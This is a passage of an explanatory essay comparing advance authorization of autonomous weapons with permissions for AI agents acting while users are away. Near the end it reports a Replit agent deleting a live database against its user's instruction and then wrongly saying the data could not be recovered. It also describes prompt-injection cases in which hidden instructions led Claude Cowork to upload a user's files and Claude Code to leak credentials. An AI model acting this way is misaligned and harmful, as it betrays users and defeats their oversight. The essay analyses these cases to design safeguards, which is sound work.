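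Sari thinks this position contradicts itself. If a person must verify the particular object, and no particular object exists at launch, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe. Sari would instead let machines perform parts of the duty if they can meet the standard the law sets for people. Since attackers must do everything feasible, a person would still have to check the target whenever doing so was practical and more reliable.

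The ICRC could answer that if staff have watched an isolated headquarters complex and established that everything in it is military, they have assessed every object the weapon could hit, even though they don't know which one it will hit. Sari might respond that the staff have already selected a target group, so the weapon is no longer autonomous. Either way, the attack could be lawful. The real disagreement is about places that nobody has examined so thoroughly, such as the 600 square kilometers in the invented order.

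For those places, Sari gives the more accurate description of what happens. At 03:40, the munition has to determine whether a signal comes from an enemy radar, because nothing else is there to do it. But Sari's argument does not make the invented order lawful. Even if tests show that the munition recognizes radars well enough, it cannot assess who is nearby. Unless the commander has good reason to expect no civilians or civilian objects near any radar the munition might attack, nobody will have done the weighing for the actual strike. In practice, this brings Sari's position quite close to the limits the ICRC wants.

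### Who is responsible for a strike that nobody saw?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, argues that losing contact with a weapon creates a gap in responsibility. If a drone flies behind enemy lines without contact, investigators may never find out what it detected or attacked. In addition, criminal law requires intent connected to a specific attack, and the commander has chosen only a class of targets. A commander whose weapon kills people unforeseeably while nobody is watching is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted.

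One reply, based on Schmitt's position, is that a person always decides whether to deploy the weapon. A June 2026 draft from the Geneva talks likewise provides that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. That settles who is responsible for the attack but does not help a prosecutor prove intent.

Another reply is that governments are responsible as well as individuals. Under Article 91 of the same protocol, a country is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, and nobody has to prove what an individual commander intended. Victims might receive money, but only if a government admits the violation or someone can compel it to pay.

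A death without a conviction is not always a gap, either. A pilot who takes reasonable care and hits the wrong building has usually committed no crime. The harder case is harm that planners can predict in general but do not intend in any particular attack. In an earlier example, a munition searching 600 square kilometers made an average of 0.12 wrong identifications per flight, so the commander should expect about 12 over 100 flights. The International Criminal Court's statute treats people as intending a result if they know it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could try to apply this to the whole series of flights, but the commander could truthfully answer that a mistake was unlikely on any single flight.

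Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the strike in Zaporizhzhia and observes that the operators chose a category of target rather than a specific victim. But the planners also appear to have chosen a gas station in a city, and a court could judge that choice without knowing what the software detected, so the strike is not the best example of a gap. The Bakhmut test illustrates the problem of evidence better, because nobody has published any record of what the drones detected.

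Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants governments that use unpredictable weapons to have enforceable duties, and the companies that build those weapons to be liable. The proposal would at least give manufacturers a reason to keep good records, and it would not depend on proving what a commander had in mind.

### Should a person decide on each killing?

There is also a moral objection, which holds that a human being should decide whether another human being dies, and that handing this decision to a machine is wrong even if the machine always identifies its target correctly. The ICRC (2021) named the loss of human judgment in the use of force as an ethical concern in its own right. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of people a "moral red line".

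A person who decides whether to attack can show mercy that the law does not require, or doubt whether a particular death is necessary. That person also has to live with the decision. All of this is lost when a machine selects the target, and better sensors would not restore it.

But war has rarely worked this way. An artillery officer who shells a trench does not decide separately whether to kill each soldier in it, and a pilot who bombs a headquarters does not know who is on duty. If the objection requires a decision about every death, it also applies to much of ordinary warfare. Its defenders could answer that the artillery officer has at least decided to attack these people now, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon may not know that they exist. This difference is significant, but it is one of degree.

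Requiring a human decision, as this objection would, could kill more civilians if software made fewer mistakes than tired and frightened soldiers. There is no good evidence that software can do this when it has to distinguish fighters from people who are surrendering, so for now the risk is hypothetical.

If applied strictly, the principle would also forbid the invented order, because the munition may kill the radar's crew without anyone having decided that these people should die. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings directly but, unlike the strict principle, would allow some attacks on military equipment even though they may kill the crew.

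The legal reasons for that distinction are stronger than the moral ones. A radar remains a radar, but within seconds a soldier can surrender or be wounded too badly to fight. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle and one preparing to fire it may look alike to a sensor. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some countries regard it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

### The Red Cross proposal and the expert group's text

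The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, including some that keep learning after activation. All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would also limit how long, over how large an area and on what scale they could operate.

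The ICRC bases these limits partly on current practice. It says armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent and usually under human supervision. It also argues that bans work best when adopted before a weapon is in common use, as the ban on blinding lasers was in 1995.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. The convention is a framework treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons, including the 1996 rules on mines. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's working draft from December 2025, contained several limits like the ICRC's. The table combines them with provisions from the June 2026 draft that Sari analyzes:

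| Subject | Red Cross proposal | Expert group's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | A ban | Functions must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| Weapons that target people | A ban | The ICRC asked the group to add one |
| Types of target | Only objects that are military by nature | Limits, without that general restriction |
| Time, area and number of attacks | Limits on each | Limits on each, within a defined perimeter |
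| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and intervention, or self-destruction where necessary | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both |

The invented order would satisfy the drafts' limits on time, area, target type, number of attacks and self-destruction, but it would fail the ICRC's test because its box contains houses and roads. The drafts and the ICRC's test would differ even more on the quadcopters near Bakhmut. They had a defined area and a short flight time, but the ICRC would ban them because they attacked people.

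The June draft requires an appropriate level of human judgment and control, which resembles the American standard but restores the word "control". It adds that this does not mean constant direct control, so a weapon whose communications are jammed could still comply. Sari criticizes the draft for not specifying which tasks a machine may perform. Some delegations also objected that the idea of human judgment and control was too vague or was not an existing rule of law.

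The ICRC wrote in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the August draft reflected areas of convergence among governments. According to another ICRC working paper, it considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations but still wanted a ban on anti-personnel systems and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, its chair later told delegates, according to a UN transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the agreement among 128 countries as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. But the text did not commit anyone to new law. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript of the closing session.

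Governments agreed most widely on principles they could describe as existing law. All delegations supported changing the draft to say that these weapons "must only", rather than "may only", be used in accordance with the law of war. Delegations also broadly recognized that people have an essential role, though not necessarily in real time. Limits on target type, duration, area and number of attacks had enough support to appear in the December draft, as did deactivation or self-destruction. A careful commander would set most of these limits anyway. A ban on targeting people had less support, and the group left open whether any of the limits would become binding.

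### The November 2026 conference

By August, over 70 countries, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The next chance to start negotiations was the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. The heads of the United Nations and the ICRC said in their joint statement that the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

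Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to finish in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reported that 163 countries had voted for a United Nations resolution on October 29, which he took as evidence of broad support for international controls.

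Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still provided for negotiations on an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms, and by 3:30 the text no longer contained them.

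The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be binding, and any party can still stop it from becoming a protocol. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Løvold clearly favors a treaty, and his account is much more specific about Russia's objections than about those of the United States. He blames both countries for weakening the text and says the September report had already been through the same process. But the overnight changes he describes came mainly from Russian demands.

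Countries that want binding rules could now negotiate them outside the CCW, as many did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, as they did with the mine ban, and Article 57 would remain the main legal test for their advance authorizations. It applies to Russia through the protocol and to the United States largely through customary law.

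## Permissions for AI agents that act while the user is away

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by using websites and other software. Its user can face a milder version of the commander's problem. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to buy a flight to Denver for under $400, from either of two named sellers, before Friday. The user then goes hiking out of phone range. If the price drops on Wednesday night, the agent can't ask whether to buy, so the user has to decide on Monday what it may do.

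### Scopes and tokens

The simplest way to let an agent make a booking is to give it a credit card number and tell it to stay under $400. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) warn against this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, because the limit then holds only if the agent works reliably and nobody tricks it. They would rather have the booking service store the card, check that the user has authorized this agent, and enforce the spending limit itself.

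They would build this on OAuth 2.0, a standard that many people have used without knowing its name, when an app asked to see their calendar. The flight agent might need the calendar too, to avoid booking over a meeting. It would get access roughly like this:

1. The agent sends the user to the calendar company's own login page with a request to read events.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request. The agent never receives the password.
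3. The company issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for this permission and expires after, say, an hour.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request. The calendar server checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers the action. The agent can read Saturday's events but cannot delete them.
5. When the token expires, the agent can get a new one with a longer-lived refresh token, unless the user has withdrawn the permission.

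A scoped permission lets a software agent perform only named actions on named resources, such as reading the user's calendar. An expiring credential, such as an access token, is a digital proof of authority that stops working at a set time unless renewed.

South and colleagues propose a delegation credential that would identify the agent to a service, along with its properties, the person it acts for and what it may do in which context. In one of their examples, a text-only agent uses a doctor's ordinary login to a medical portal. The portal gives it every record, including a video it cannot process, and the doctor overlooks a note that the diagnosis left some information out. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested a human review.

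They also propose a way to turn permissions in ordinary language into rules that people can audit. A server cannot check "a cheap flight this week", so someone has to turn it into a price, a list of sellers and a date. A commander's staff similarly turns the wish to protect some bombers into a rectangle and a target profile.

### What the user signs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. In April 2026, Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2, which added "Human Not Present" payments for purchases like the hiker's. That version is apparently still the current one. The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops open standards.

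The user signs two documents, which AP2 calls mandates. A checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate limits how it may pay. Both are "open" at first, which means that they contain limits instead of a finished purchase. Under the rules in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app on the user's phone, displays them. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the app signs both with the user's key. No language model may run this step. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
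3. The user leaves. On Wednesday the agent finds a ticket for $380, and the seller signs a record of the ticket and its price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates that name this exact purchase, and presents them together with the open ones.
5. The credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
6. The seller checks the checkout mandate and has its payment processor take the money. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

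In a simpler arrangement, the company that provides the agent signs the open mandates in place of the user. Sellers must then trust that the company asked the user first.

The price limit has to be exact. AP2 sets the maximum in cents and allows any amount up to and including it, so "under $400" becomes 39,999. But the documentation's own example has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote 39,999 to mean cents and another read it as dollars, the agent could spend a hundred times too much.

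The limit on items is harder to use. AP2's standard rule compares the purchase with a list of product identifiers. This works for a particular pair of shoes, but a user who wants any Saturday flight to Denver cannot list tickets that sellers have not offered yet. That user needs to authorize a target class, but the rule covers only particular targets. Developers can define new kinds of limit, perhaps for a route and a travel date. If the user sets no limit on items, the agent may buy anything the two sellers offer for under $400, including a gift card.

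A seller that receives a kind of limit it does not recognize must treat the limit as failed. It can then ask the user to come back and approve the purchase directly. The American directive has a similar rule for weapons. The hiker will not answer, so the agent will buy nothing, which is usually tolerable for a flight.

### Who checks each limit, and who counts

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file tricks a language model into following someone else's instructions. Other parties must therefore check the limits with ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. A malicious page might still lead the agent to book a bad flight, but the checks would block a $900 flight that is over the limit.

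To protect the user's privacy, the seller receives the checkout mandate and the wallet receives the payment mandate. So only the seller checks whether the user allowed the ticket, even though the seller profits from the sale. A dishonest seller could let the wrong ticket through, but the signed documents would be good evidence against it in a dispute.

Limiting the number of purchases is harder than checking a single purchase. Suppose the agent buys a ticket from both sellers at once. Each sale is under $400 and each seller is on the list, so both may pass, and the user owes nearly $800. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection. However, the agent's own software has to enforce that rule. The wallet and the card network may reject a duplicate but are not required to.

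Someone outside the agent needs to keep a running total of its spending. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Lan and colleagues' addition to AP2, which makes each authorization work only once. It also proposes its own protocol, which reserves money against the user's overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. A munition with one warhead needs no such record because it cannot attack twice. But if a commander launches six munitions and wants only two attacks, the munitions need a shared count, which jamming would prevent them from keeping.

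The agent might also hand part of the job to a second agent. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover this, but *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) requires each further grant to fit inside the previous one:

scope(next grant) ⊆ scope(previous grant)

An agent with a $400 spending limit could give a helper a limit of $350 but not $450, because a helper's limit cannot exceed the agent's own. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies the same rule to permitted services, actions and expiry dates. The rule alone does not limit total spending, because two helpers with $350 limits could together spend $700.

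All of this depends on sellers and banks taking part. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a shopping standard that works with AP2, a seller that has agreed to use mandates for a session must refuse any purchase that lacks one. But PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for exchanging this information and asked for comments. For now, most online payments do not work the way the flight purchase does.

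### Why short lifetimes replace revocation

Suppose the hiker finds a signal on Tuesday and wants to cancel. If every verifier checked with the issuer that a credential was still valid, the cancellation would take effect almost at once. But the issuer may be unreachable, and checking slows down each request, so many systems let the verifier check the credential's signature with a key it already has. The verifier can then establish who issued the credential and when it expires, but not whether anyone has withdrawn it. A munition under jamming has much the same problem, because it can't determine whether its commander has withdrawn the authorization to attack.

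Both of them can still read a clock. If an issuer hands out credentials that last five minutes and stops renewing them after a cancellation, the agent's authority soon ends, even though nobody has told the verifier anything. *VERA* (2026), a paper on withdrawing authority from agents, gives a formula for how much an agent can do in the meantime:

*N* = *v* × (*L* + *d*)

Here *N* is the largest number of actions the agent can take on withdrawn authority, *v* is how many it takes per minute, *L* is the credential's lifetime in minutes, and *d* is the delay before news of the withdrawal spreads. Suppose an agent makes 10 requests a minute, the delay is one minute, and the whole task takes 84 hours, from Monday noon to the end of Thursday:

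| Lifetime of each credential | Most requests after withdrawal | Credentials needed for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 1,008 |
| 1 hour | 610 | 84 |
| 24 hours | 14,410 | 4 |
| 84 hours | 50,410 | 1 |

These rates are invented, and they suit an agent that reads or changes records better than one that buys a single ticket.

Short-lived credentials also make the agent depend on its link to the issuer. If the issuer's server fails for ten minutes, an agent with five-minute credentials has to stop. A military order that permits an attack only within 30 minutes of the last message from headquarters works like an expiring credential, so an enemy can prevent the attack by jamming the link for longer than that. Coded locks on nuclear weapons raised the same problem.

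AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish, and its sample mandates last one hour. The flight search needs 84 hours, and the hiker is away and can't approve a new mandate, so he or she has to sign one long mandate before leaving. The documentation recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't give a procedure for withdrawing one from the seller or the wallet. On Tuesday the hiker could tell the agent to stop, which works if the agent obeys, or ask the bank to block the card.

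*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that withdrawing a permission should cancel the agent's credentials and also stop any automated actions it has pending. *Agent Authenticator* includes a mechanism for part of this. The component that holds the agent's keys destroys them when it receives a signal that somebody has withdrawn the agent's authority. Because the signal may not arrive, the design also gives each mandate an expiry date.

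Withdrawing one permission may not stop an agent that has another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that under *VERA*'s rules an agent shared by several people keeps its access as long as one independent grant remains valid. If the hiker's partner had also authorized the purchase, the agent could still buy the ticket.

### Fewer questions and firmer boundaries

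The best available evidence that limits set in advance can replace constant approval comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. At first it asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each as they received more.

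In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced features built on sandboxing, in which the operating system limits what the agent can reach. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in its project folder without asking, but it has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%.

Neither percentage measures harm. Most of the requests users approved may have been harmless, and a drop in interruptions does not show that accidents fell. Anthropic's argument for the sandbox also rests on the fact that the agent cannot change a file outside its folder, even if the model makes a mistake and the user is not paying attention.

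Anthropic also has software that approves safer actions automatically. It blocks about 83% of overeager actions. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which neither the hiker nor a commander whose link has failed can do.

The 93% figure also gives some reason to worry that people who confirm targets over a working link will approve them out of habit. The comparison is loose because requests to fire a warhead are always dangerous, unlike most requests to edit a file.

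### Harm within the permissions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, and Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation, and nothing outside the agent enforced it because the agent still had access that allowed it to delete the database.

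Asking the user for approval does not always help. *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a blog post from the company Develeap, describes a developer who approved a cleanup command that erased an entire home directory. The account is secondhand, but the mistake is easy to make.

A well-placed boundary would have limited both accidents. A case that Anthropic published in 2026 is more troubling because the boundary worked as designed. A filter let Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, contact only approved internet addresses, including that of an Anthropic service the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could put a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the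 address, which was on the approved list.

Anthropic concluded that approving an address amounts to approving everything an agent can do there. It now blocks requests to its service unless they carry the credential issued for the agent's session. The hiker's list of sellers has the same weakness if it lets the agent buy gift cards as well as flights. An engagement box also has this weakness if friendly troops have captured a radar inside it.

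In a controlled test in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included a step that copied login credentials to an outside server. The researcher ran the instructions 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. Because the request came from the authorized user, the agent's defenses against suspicious instructions had little to detect. Blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them would have prevented the leak. Some of the systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* keep credentials from the agent by having an intermediary hold them, check each request and carry it out.

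### The comparison and where it fails

The limits on the invented munition match those on the flight purchase quite closely. The table is based on the assumption that the sellers use mandates and that the hiker has found a way to describe the flight.

| Weapon and software terms | Invented order | Flight purchase | Who checks the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement box and scope | 20 by 30 kilometers, minus two zones | Two named sellers | Seller and wallet |
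| Time window and expiry | 02:00 to 04:00 | Until the end of Thursday | Seller and wallet |
| Number of attacks and budget | One attack | One ticket under $400 | Wallet for the price, partly the agent for the number |
| Target class and permitted action | Air-defense radars | Tickets that fit the description | Seller |
| Conditions for stopping | Self-destruction at 04:00 | Refusal if a limit fails or is unclear | Seller and wallet |

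The most important difference, shown in the last column, is that the seller, the wallet and the bank stay online while the user is offline, and they can refuse a $900 ticket however badly the agent malfunctions. The munition has only its own instruments, and an enemy can send false signals to its navigation and its radar receiver. A seller can also deceive an agent, but the wallet checks the amount in the payment mandate and does not rely on the agent's reading of a web page.

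Expiry is also more dependable for a purchase than for a munition. A seller only has to compare two dates to refuse an expired mandate, but a munition has to destroy itself, and the self-destruct mechanism can fail, as it does in some scattered mines.

Many purchases made by an AI agent can be reversed. A hiker who returns from a trip may be able to cancel a ticket the agent bought or dispute the charge. Some of an agent's mistakes are permanent, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket or letting a hacker copy files, but a mistaken attack can kill people. A user who sets a careless spending limit mostly risks their own money, while a commander's careless order can endanger people who had no say in it, such as a family sheltering near a radar.

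### What each field can learn from the other

Writers on software agents borrow military language. Vellum's *Google's AP2*, which describes an earlier version of the protocol, says a signed mandate specifies the "rules of engagement", and Anthropic writes about capping an agent's "blast radius". These phrases are more figures of speech than arguments about weapons. Burak Oktenli's proposal for weapons is a closer parallel to software permissions, because it treats authority to attack as a permission that lapses when the evidence for it fails.

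The main lesson from weapons is that a purchase can stay within its limits after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the organizers cancel the Denver meeting on Tuesday. The $380 ticket still satisfies both mandates on Wednesday, just as a radar still fits the target profile after headquarters has cancelled the bombers. The agent has an advantage over the weapon because it may be able to read the cancellation in the user's email and understand what it means. So the user should tell the agent what the trip is for and ask it not to buy the ticket if that reason no longer holds.

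The agent should be able to use that discretion only to decline actions the user has permitted. It may decide against a $380 ticket, but it should not be able to spend $410 because the meeting seems important. A false email could then trick it into missing a cheap flight but not into exceeding the limit. The same rule would suit a munition that could judge some situations for itself. It could hold fire for reasons its commander had not listed, but could never use the commander's intent as a reason to attack outside the box.

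Weapon designers could copy AP2's separation between the software that chooses actions and the software that enforces limits. The program that recognizes radars should not also decide whether the munition is inside its box, and if the munition cannot evaluate one of its limits, it should treat that limit as failed. Designers could also test these limits the way Anthropic tested its own, by having people try to cause harm without breaking them. Anthropic published several of its failures, and an army that cannot do the same could still show its results to the officials who approve its weapons.
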